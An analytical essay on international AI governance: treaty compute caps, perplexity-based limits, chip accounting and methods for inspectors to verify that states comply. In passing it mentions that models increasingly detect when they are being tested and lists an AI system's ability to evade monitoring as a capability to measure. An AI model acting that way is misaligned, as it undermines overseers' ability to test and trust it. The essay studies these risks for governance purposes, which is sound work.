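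ITER's treaty contains one remedy, an independent management assessment every two years. The first two assessments were critical but changed too little. After the third, the council accepted every recommendation, but the starting date slipped by another fourteen years. An AGI project should have the same requirement, but hold the assessments more often and publish at least a summary of each.

The members' own auditors have probably done more to inform the public. GAO found that US costs had grown substantially and that ITER's international schedule was unreliable. By 2014, official estimates for the American share, only 9.1% of the project, went as high as $6.5 billion, which at the exchange rate of the time was almost the original budget for the whole reactor. These auditors could see so much partly because each member runs its own contracts. Hiring one company instead would save money but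 end that access, so the treaty should let every founder's auditor examine the contractor's accounts, with security clearance where necessary.

### Staff who answer to their own governments

ITER has to match the nationalities of its staff to the members' contributions, which is one reason the 2013 assessment found its management inflexible. Japan also won the right to name the first director general, as consolation for losing the reactor site to Europe, and the members later let it name the second, Osamu Motojima. Motojima told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to choose the best person for a job without regard to nationality. The council's chairman replied that Motojima had that power but did not always resist political pressure.

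The usual remedy for divided loyalties is a rule like Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat and one of the UN's most senior officials, still secretly passed information to the CIA before he defected in 1978. Staff with divided loyalties in a fusion project might steer a contract towards their own country, but in an AGI project they could copy the model or train it to favour their government.

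A written promise is therefore not enough. The project should hire people directly instead of borrowing them from governments that control their later careers, and it should require two people of different nationalities to approve any change to the training code or any access to the weights. That rule would be hard to follow if the project hired purely on merit and nearly all the best engineers were American. The project should therefore reserve some posts by nationality, even though this departs from hiring purely on merit, but only for the jobs that guard the model.

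### The member that pays the most

The largest contributor can dominate an organisation without using its votes. The United States and China account for 45% of the budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and both increasingly pay late. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026).

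This influence can do good. In 2014 US Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to cut all $150 million that the US government had requested for ITER for the following year, and the pressure helped push the council into reforms that earlier reviews had failed to produce. The United States could do this while paying 9.1% of the bill and without running the project. In MacAskill's plan it would pay about 58% of the initial cost, so even a few months' delay in payment could stop a training run. It could use the threat of delay to get its way on the major decisions that are supposed to require its allies' consent.

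The UN takes away a country's vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' dues. The rule has some effect, since the United States paid enough in 1999 to keep its vote, but it lets a country fall nearly two years behind without penalty. An AGI project could instead collect the money for each training run in advance and transfer part of a late payer's shares to the members that cover the shortfall. The American government would probably resist a rule that could make it lose its majority.

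Once the project made a profit, it would depend less on any member's payments. That would reduce American pressure on the allies, but no parliament could then force a reform by refusing to pay. The founders would therefore have to put the audits and the tribunal into the treaty while the project still needed their money.

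## Limits on AI development outside the project

MAGIC and the Intelsat venture both depend on a rule that stops outsiders from training large models. Forethought would set the limit for members at 10²⁷ FLOP, and MAGIC would set it at 10²⁴. Other drafts, unlike MAGIC, apply the rule to everyone and exempt no laboratory. In each case, negotiators must define the ban precisely enough for companies to obey it and inspectors to check compliance.

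A treaty that only banned building superintelligence would be too imprecise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test a system for that ability. The paper's draft agreement therefore adds numerical limits, which would be the main constraint in practice, and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

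### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They published the draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body they jointly control would run it.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
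| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban covers training runs well below the frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. People could go on using those models, and no government could recall the many whose weights have been published. But the lower limit on further training would stop anyone from improving these models much.

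To train a model in the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

States would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than sixteen H100s on their territory and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection.

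The definitions limit each training run but leave open whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it is not, a developer could repeatedly train an old model with just under 10²² FLOP and never need approval. Counting all the training a model has received would close this gap.

### How long sixteen chips would take

The cap on training and the limit on clusters should fit together, so that nobody can reach the cap in a reasonable time on chips that they need not declare. The time is

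cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed in use)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, training uses perhaps half of a chip's top speed, so sixteen chips would perform about 7.9×10¹⁵ operations per second. Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take 1.26×10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. At that speed, the cluster would reach the monitored level of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. Using 8-bit numbers would not help a developer stay under the cap, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

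Two years is long enough to deter most people, but ten clusters working together could reach the cap in about 73 days. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the cap in under three hours and complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months. The cap therefore offers little protection against a government that expels the inspectors and keeps its data centres.

### Three other ways to draw the line

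*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling two years earlier. The treaty bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to regulate those above 10²¹, for instance through outside audits and risk assessments. It also bans human-level AI, whatever its size. States must report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the treaty sets no specific number of chips.

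Two details of Miotti's wording would cause problems. His ban covers possessing and using a system as well as building it, so states would have to shut down GPT-4 and every larger model. MIRI's version doesn't restrict existing models, which would make it much easier for governments to sign. Miotti also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that it had used almost no FLOP.

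The Existential Risk Observatory's paper *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would need to join. According to Belfield's list, the network that existed in 2024 had no Chinese member.

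This would restrict companies much less than a fixed cap, because they could keep building better models for as long as the audits went well. But it is hard to decide what risk is unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory points to American nuclear regulators, who aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor core will be damaged. Engineers can estimate that probability from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on how AI systems escape control, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

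Scher and colleagues also object to waiting because the auditors might find a dangerous ability only in a finished model. Governments would then have to control how people used that model, which is harder than preventing its training. This is a strong argument against letting training proceed until somebody proves it dangerous, but a weaker one against audits in general, because the institutes could require a developer to show that a run was safe before starting it.

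Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict who can train large models rather than how large the models may be. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest AI chips to a state unless an international agency had found that the state was following the agency's safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states outside the inspection system.

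Belfield proposes introducing the agreement in four phases. First, chipmakers and their biggest customers would record every advanced chip in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then trace who was responsible for each chip. In the third phase, manufacturers would add security features to the chips. Members would withhold chips from non-members only in the last phase. Few buyers of ordinary electronics would notice, because the agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

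The agreement needs very few members to work. All the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and a country that loses access to new chips falls behind within a few years. But Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows some states to have the chips and not others. It would also give outsiders a reason to learn how to train good models with fewer chips, which would weaken every limit based on compute.

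### A fixed cap weakens every year

A compute cap meant to keep AI below a certain level of ability has to be lowered over time, because reaching the same ability takes less compute each year. Epoch AI estimates this decline by comparing models' abilities with the compute used to train them, and separating the gains due to better software from those due to more compute. Regulators, in contrast, expect their thresholds to rise as frontier models advance.

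Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that training efficiency triples each year. If that continued, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP *t* years into the treaty would be equivalent to a run of 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP at the efficiency of the year the treaty began.

| Years after the start | What a run at the cap is worth | Cap that would hold ability steady | Time for 16 H100s to match the original cap |
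|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10²⁴ | 1×10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1×10²⁵ | 1.2×10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.4×10²⁶ | 4.1×10²¹ | 3 days |

After three years, a developer could legally train a model better than GPT-4, and after five, a legal training run would be roughly equivalent to a frontier run of 2025.

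The true rate may now be higher than threefold. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since early 2026 OpenAI's models have been improving about seven times faster than before on one measure of how well they predict text. Larger training runs may explain part of this, so the finding does not give a new figure for efficiency. But some improvements may work only in very large models, which would make the threefold rate too high for models under the cap.

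Lowering the cap each year would keep AI capabilities steady, but the limit on undeclared chips would have to fall with it. A limit of sixteen H100s would drop to about five after one year and about a fifth of an H100 after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so by then governments would have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

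The drafts also make it hard to lower the cap in time. Miotti's treaty relies on a conference held in Geneva at least once a year. In the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately if there is a security risk, but only for thirty days, after which either the United States or China can block the change. A companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of fifteen states that can decide by majority. It would be safer for the cap to fall automatically each year unless a vote stops it.

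### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop the improvements themselves. Their agreement would restrict research that could make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on training across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. States could not let anyone fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

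Even an imperfectly enforced ban on algorithmic research could help a great deal. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then in a little over four years a training run at the compute cap could achieve what now takes a hundred times as much compute. If the ban cut annual growth to a factor of 1.3, that would take almost eighteen years. But one large discovery could offset years of slower progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven on its own.

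One objection to banning research is that governments should not decide what scientists may think about. Scher and colleagues accept that such bans are "normally a bad idea" and defend this one only as necessary, because AI could still become more capable through better algorithms if governments limited only computers. They also cite precedents, such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The courts have never settled whether that violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot.

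A better precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But those scientists agreed to the rules themselves, and the rules covered only specific experiments. The MIRI agreement would impose much wider restrictions on AI research, and many researchers in the field do not accept that the danger is so great.

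The restrictions are also vague. They cover a method if it would "significantly" raise abilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, and researchers often cannot know that until they have tried it. Safety and capability research also overlap. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Scher and colleagues propose an office within the technical body to answer researchers' questions and revise the categories, much as an American agency does for nuclear secrets. Researchers could also report accidental discoveries through a secure channel. These measures would help scientists who want to obey, but they would give officials a great deal of power over a whole field.

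The rule for monitored training runs is clearer. Developers may use only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, so an inspector can check the code against a list instead of guessing how a new idea will turn out.

Enforcement is the most serious problem, because an algorithm can be worked out on paper. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that most of them want a legal job and a good reputation. That is plausible for public research, which would shrink quickly without journals, salaries or conferences, but less so for a secret state programme. The agreement also leaves room for experiments, since sixteen undeclared chips could complete about fifty runs of just under 10²² FLOP in a year.

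The MIRI draft is also out of date in one important respect. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have since begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. The draft lets people keep running existing models, and a data centre full of them could do the banned research without human scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such systems exist, a treaty must control how people use them as well as how they train new ones. As of December 2026, a treaty based on their draft would need such a rule from the start.

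### Limits measured by perplexity

A limit on how good a model is, instead of how much compute went into it, would not weaken as algorithms improved. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested such a measure in November 2026, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

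log-perplexity = the average of −log *p* over the whole text

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the model's loss.

On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has improved by a definite amount.

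The limit could start to matter very soon. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's score has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. At the newer rate, a developer's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, rather than the almost three years it would have taken at the older rate.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and a treaty would have to settle all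 three questions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss is measured after pre-training, so it misses what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability.

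A ban on models with a loss below 0.90 would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on the same index, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. Kaplan adds that developers could adjust their training or the format of the test to improve their position, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

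Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring the score per character would correct this. All the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

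In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers perplexity a useful measure, as do some staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One staff member considers it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also forecast perplexity before training and measure it during training, so an inspector could stop a run before it crossed the limit, which is not possible with tests of a finished model's abilities.

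Kaplan would combine several measures, including an AI system's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring the speedup would cover the main gap in the MIRI draft, but companies would have to let outsiders examine their internal work, and nobody could measure it at a site a state had hidden. Compute is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips in a building. A treaty would probably need a compute cap to decide which sites and runs require inspection, and measures like Kaplan's to decide which of the declared runs may continue.

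## Checking that states comply

Inspectors can hold a training run to a compute cap only if they know which chips are doing the training. Checking a treaty therefore starts with counting the AI chips that factories make. Inspectors then have to locate those chips, learn what their owners use them for, and look for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they focus mostly on supervising known chips, and less on tracking new chips or detecting hidden ones.

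Governments could report on their own compliance, and the EU, the United States and China already have some reporting rules for AI developers. But a state that intends to cheat can file a false report, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks.

### Counting the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because so few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and they expect this to stay true for some years.

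Inspectors would keep accounts of chips, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Each chip that passes its factory test would get an entry in a registry, and the number made should equal the total installed, stored, in transit or destroyed. Suppliers' records would provide a second check. If a company declared a million chips that each need six stacks of memory, but memory makers had sold it 6.6 million stacks, inspectors should ask about the other 600,000, which are enough for 100,000 more chips.

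These accounts would reveal prices, customers and the share of chips that fail testing, all of which chipmakers keep secret. Inspectors could do most of their checks with only serial numbers and totals. They would also need access to Chinese factories, since China makes some AI chips of its own. All of this is technically possible, because the companies already keep the records.

Chips made years ago are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even an excellent inventory would have gaps that matter, because a 1% error in the total is about 200,000 chips.

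### Locating them

The record of a chip's first sale does not show who has it now. In November, AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought Nvidia H200 chips from a local supplier, despite being on an American trade blacklist since 2001. Three times that year, President Trump had approved a crackdown on companies suspected of supplying such chips, but his Commerce Secretary had not carried it out, a failure that better tracking would not have fixed.

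The simplest way to locate chips is to visit them. Each owner would declare its sites and the serial numbers of the chips at each one. Inspectors would count the machines, check some serial numbers at random and leave cameras at the exits to make sure no chips left unnoticed. MIRI suggests an arrangement like the START treaties, under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's nuclear forces. The last of them, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

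*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. They also expose sensitive information. A visitor could see how the operator connects and cools its machines, and an adversary could use a list of military data centres to choose targets. New START let the host cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying them, and operators could cover server racks in the same way.

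A chip could also report its location. A trusted server sends it a question, the chip signs the answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. This would reveal only the chip's rough position, and inspectors would not need to visit. But it depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

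Inspectors will not have access to some chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. A treaty on AI training could exclude most of these devices, because the few chips in a drone cannot train a frontier model.

### Learning what they are doing

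The easiest thing for an inspector to verify is that chips are switched off, because a data centre that is off draws almost no power. Confirming this reveals nothing about anyone's models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable last resort. Shutdown is also very expensive, because the same chips could be running hospital software or answering customers' questions.

If the chips stay on, inspectors could work beside the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could examine hardware and question employees would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This needs no new technology, but it exposes more information than any other method, because an inspector who can read the training code well enough to judge it can also remember it. Much of the research in 2026 is therefore on ways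 to check a chip's computations without seeing them.

One possible way to check compliance is to measure the electric current that AI chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The probe is outside the chip, so the operator's software cannot alter the readings. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted activity, either running a finished model or sitting idle, and it raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

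Detectors in earlier studies learned from labelled examples of training. They were right 97–98% of the time on ordinary tests, but one caught only 43% of training that its operator had disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson's detector avoids this problem by learning only what is allowed, but it depends on an honest and complete recording of the allowed work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so an inspector would at least notice the mistake. But if the operator corrupted the recording, the detector could miss training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

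The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger thousands at once. A real data centre would still be a much harder test, because Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

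Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a chatbot sends in its answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

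The restriction works much better with a high compute cap than with a low one. A group of 128 H100 chips running at half their top 8-bit speed would need about 250 years to reach Forethought's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but three months to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty with the lower cap would need smaller groups or a second kind of check.

### Checking the work without seeing it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), describes a way to check what a data centre computes without revealing its data. The method relies on digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the data.

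1. A device on each cable into the data centre copies the traffic, calculates fingerprints of it and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. An optical splitter lets the operator confirm that nothing else goes out.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator has to produce the data that matches them, and cannot substitute other data without changing the fingerprints.
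4. A sealed computer repeats the declared work on that data and tells the inspectors only whether the result complies with the rules.

The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, so most of the risk to secrets comes from the sealed computer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a similar scheme, would keep that computer inside the monitored site and off every outside network. Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed computer. As Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. The working draft treats such proofs as a second option once they mature.

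Devices that record traffic entering and leaving a data centre would make it hard to take the results of secret work out through the cables, but would not directly stop the work. A government could still use a forbidden model inside the building unless inspectors had other checks there. Checking work by repeating it is also difficult, because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance.

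The same tools could help with limits on what a model can do. If a treaty let a model run only after it passed certain tests, inspectors would need to know that the model in use was the one that had passed. They could confirm this by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims the company wants to make checkable, along with whether training follows agreed code and data. But testing a model is harder than identifying it. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing models is still in its early stages, so inspectors could be sure they had the right model and still miss a dangerous ability.

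### Three hundred random checks

Inspectors do not have to repeat all of a data centre's work. Suppose the operator divides its records into segments, 1% of the segments are false, and the inspectors check 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The answer is the same for a million segments or a billion, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. It depends heavily on how much of the record is false.

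| Share of segments that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 9,400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.032% | 9% | 62% | 95% |

The last row matters for a strict treaty. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would perform about 3.1×10²⁷ operations, and one percent of that is 31 times MIRI's cap. A single secret run at the cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, would use only 0.032% of the year's work, so inspectors would need about 9,400 checks to have a 95% chance of finding part of it. If each check repeats an hour of one chip's work, they would repeat only 9,400 of the year's 876 million chip-hours.

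The calculation assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would find at least one false segment 78% of the time instead of 95%. The inspectors also have to choose the segments after the operator has committed to the records. Otherwise, the operator could make sure the chosen segments were genuine.

A state's declaration has to cover all its chips. If it leaves out a tenth of them, inspectors could repeat every declared segment, find nothing wrong, and still learn nothing about the undeclared chips.

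Honest operators will fail some checks too. If faulty hardware or rounding made 0.1% of honest segments fail, there would be a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. Treating every failure as cheating would soon wreck the treaty, but cheats could also blame faults if every failure were excused. The working draft proposes that the two sides study typical errors beforehand and agree on steps for finding the cause of a failure. A failed segment might lead first to a repeat on different hardware, then to a request for more records, and only then to a visit.

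### Looking for undeclared sites

The method for finding hidden chips depends on how much the suspected state cooperates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides the methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the state's permission, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Analysts can use satellite images without the state's permission, and can recognise a large data centre in them mainly by its cooling equipment, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

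Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign disappears as sites get smaller. The table also shows how long each site would take to reach two of the proposed caps, assuming its H100s run at half their top 8-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on a small building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
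| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

Software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in one test and missed all four below it. That is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But if the figures are roughly right, satellites would help enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site small enough to escape them would need years to reach it. They would help very little with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each time the cap was lowered to account for better algorithms, hidden sites would become harder to find. A state that deliberately concealed a site might hide more than 10,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

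Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws steady power, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to investigate one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The records also come from power companies, which a government may control, and they reveal how much energy the country's factories use.

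Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on spotting secret buildings. A state could spread its chips, and even a single training run, over many small buildings. If the registry is good, inspectors know how many missing chips to look for. Without a registry, they have to search every plausible building in the country.

A treaty can let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such a "challenge inspection", but no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear making a false accusation, or facing a demand for an inspection in return. An AI treaty could make short-notice visits routine by having inspectors choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

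People who work on a secret project are another source of evidence, and may be the best one on forbidden research, which can take place without a large data centre. If 200 people knew about a project and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. The real chance could be far lower, because the same fear could keep everyone silent. Whistleblowers need a secure way to contact inspectors, and probably a safe country for themselves and their families. Inspectors can also interview employees who would never come forward on their own, but those employees may disclose unrelated secrets. Both methods will become weaker as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer people will know enough to report it.

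### What the IAEA missed

The IAEA has done this kind of checking on nuclear material for decades. It checks each state's accounts of its material, visits sites, installs seals and cameras, and analyzes satellite images and environmental samples. It looks for losses as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what one bomb requires.

In Iraq, these methods missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check the material it declared. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had already been visiting. The IAEA had mostly checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct and had done little to find out whether they were complete. Random checks of AI work would leave the same gap.

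The IAEA's powers grew in the 1990s. In 1992 its board confirmed that it could look for undeclared material. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, which can reveal enrichment long after it has stopped. An Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states to report much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges, and to admit inspectors with as little as two hours' notice in some cases. More than 140 states have brought it into force. But the protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA still depends on tips. For example, an exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

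Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, and a delay that long would be too slow for an AI treaty. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same amount of compute could do 729 times as much training after six years. So inspectors should have the right to look for undeclared chips from the first day.

Recording of data centre activity should also start early. Uranium dust stays on a wall for years, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of what it computed last month. Without records made at the time, inspectors who arrive later may be unable to reconstruct what a data centre did.

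The IAEA is also a poor precedent because its full inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have to start with the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because the two most powerful states inspected each other.

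Those treaties took years of bargaining over access. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only on the number of inspections a year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. Negotiators on AI may face the same choice between accepting weak checks and leaving an activity out of a treaty.

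### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. A small office in Geneva collects annual reports, which many members do not send.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Western governments learned the programme's full extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, even though it employed tens of thousands of people, which suggests that relying too much on whistleblowers is risky.

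Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Opponents of AI inspections will probably make both arguments.

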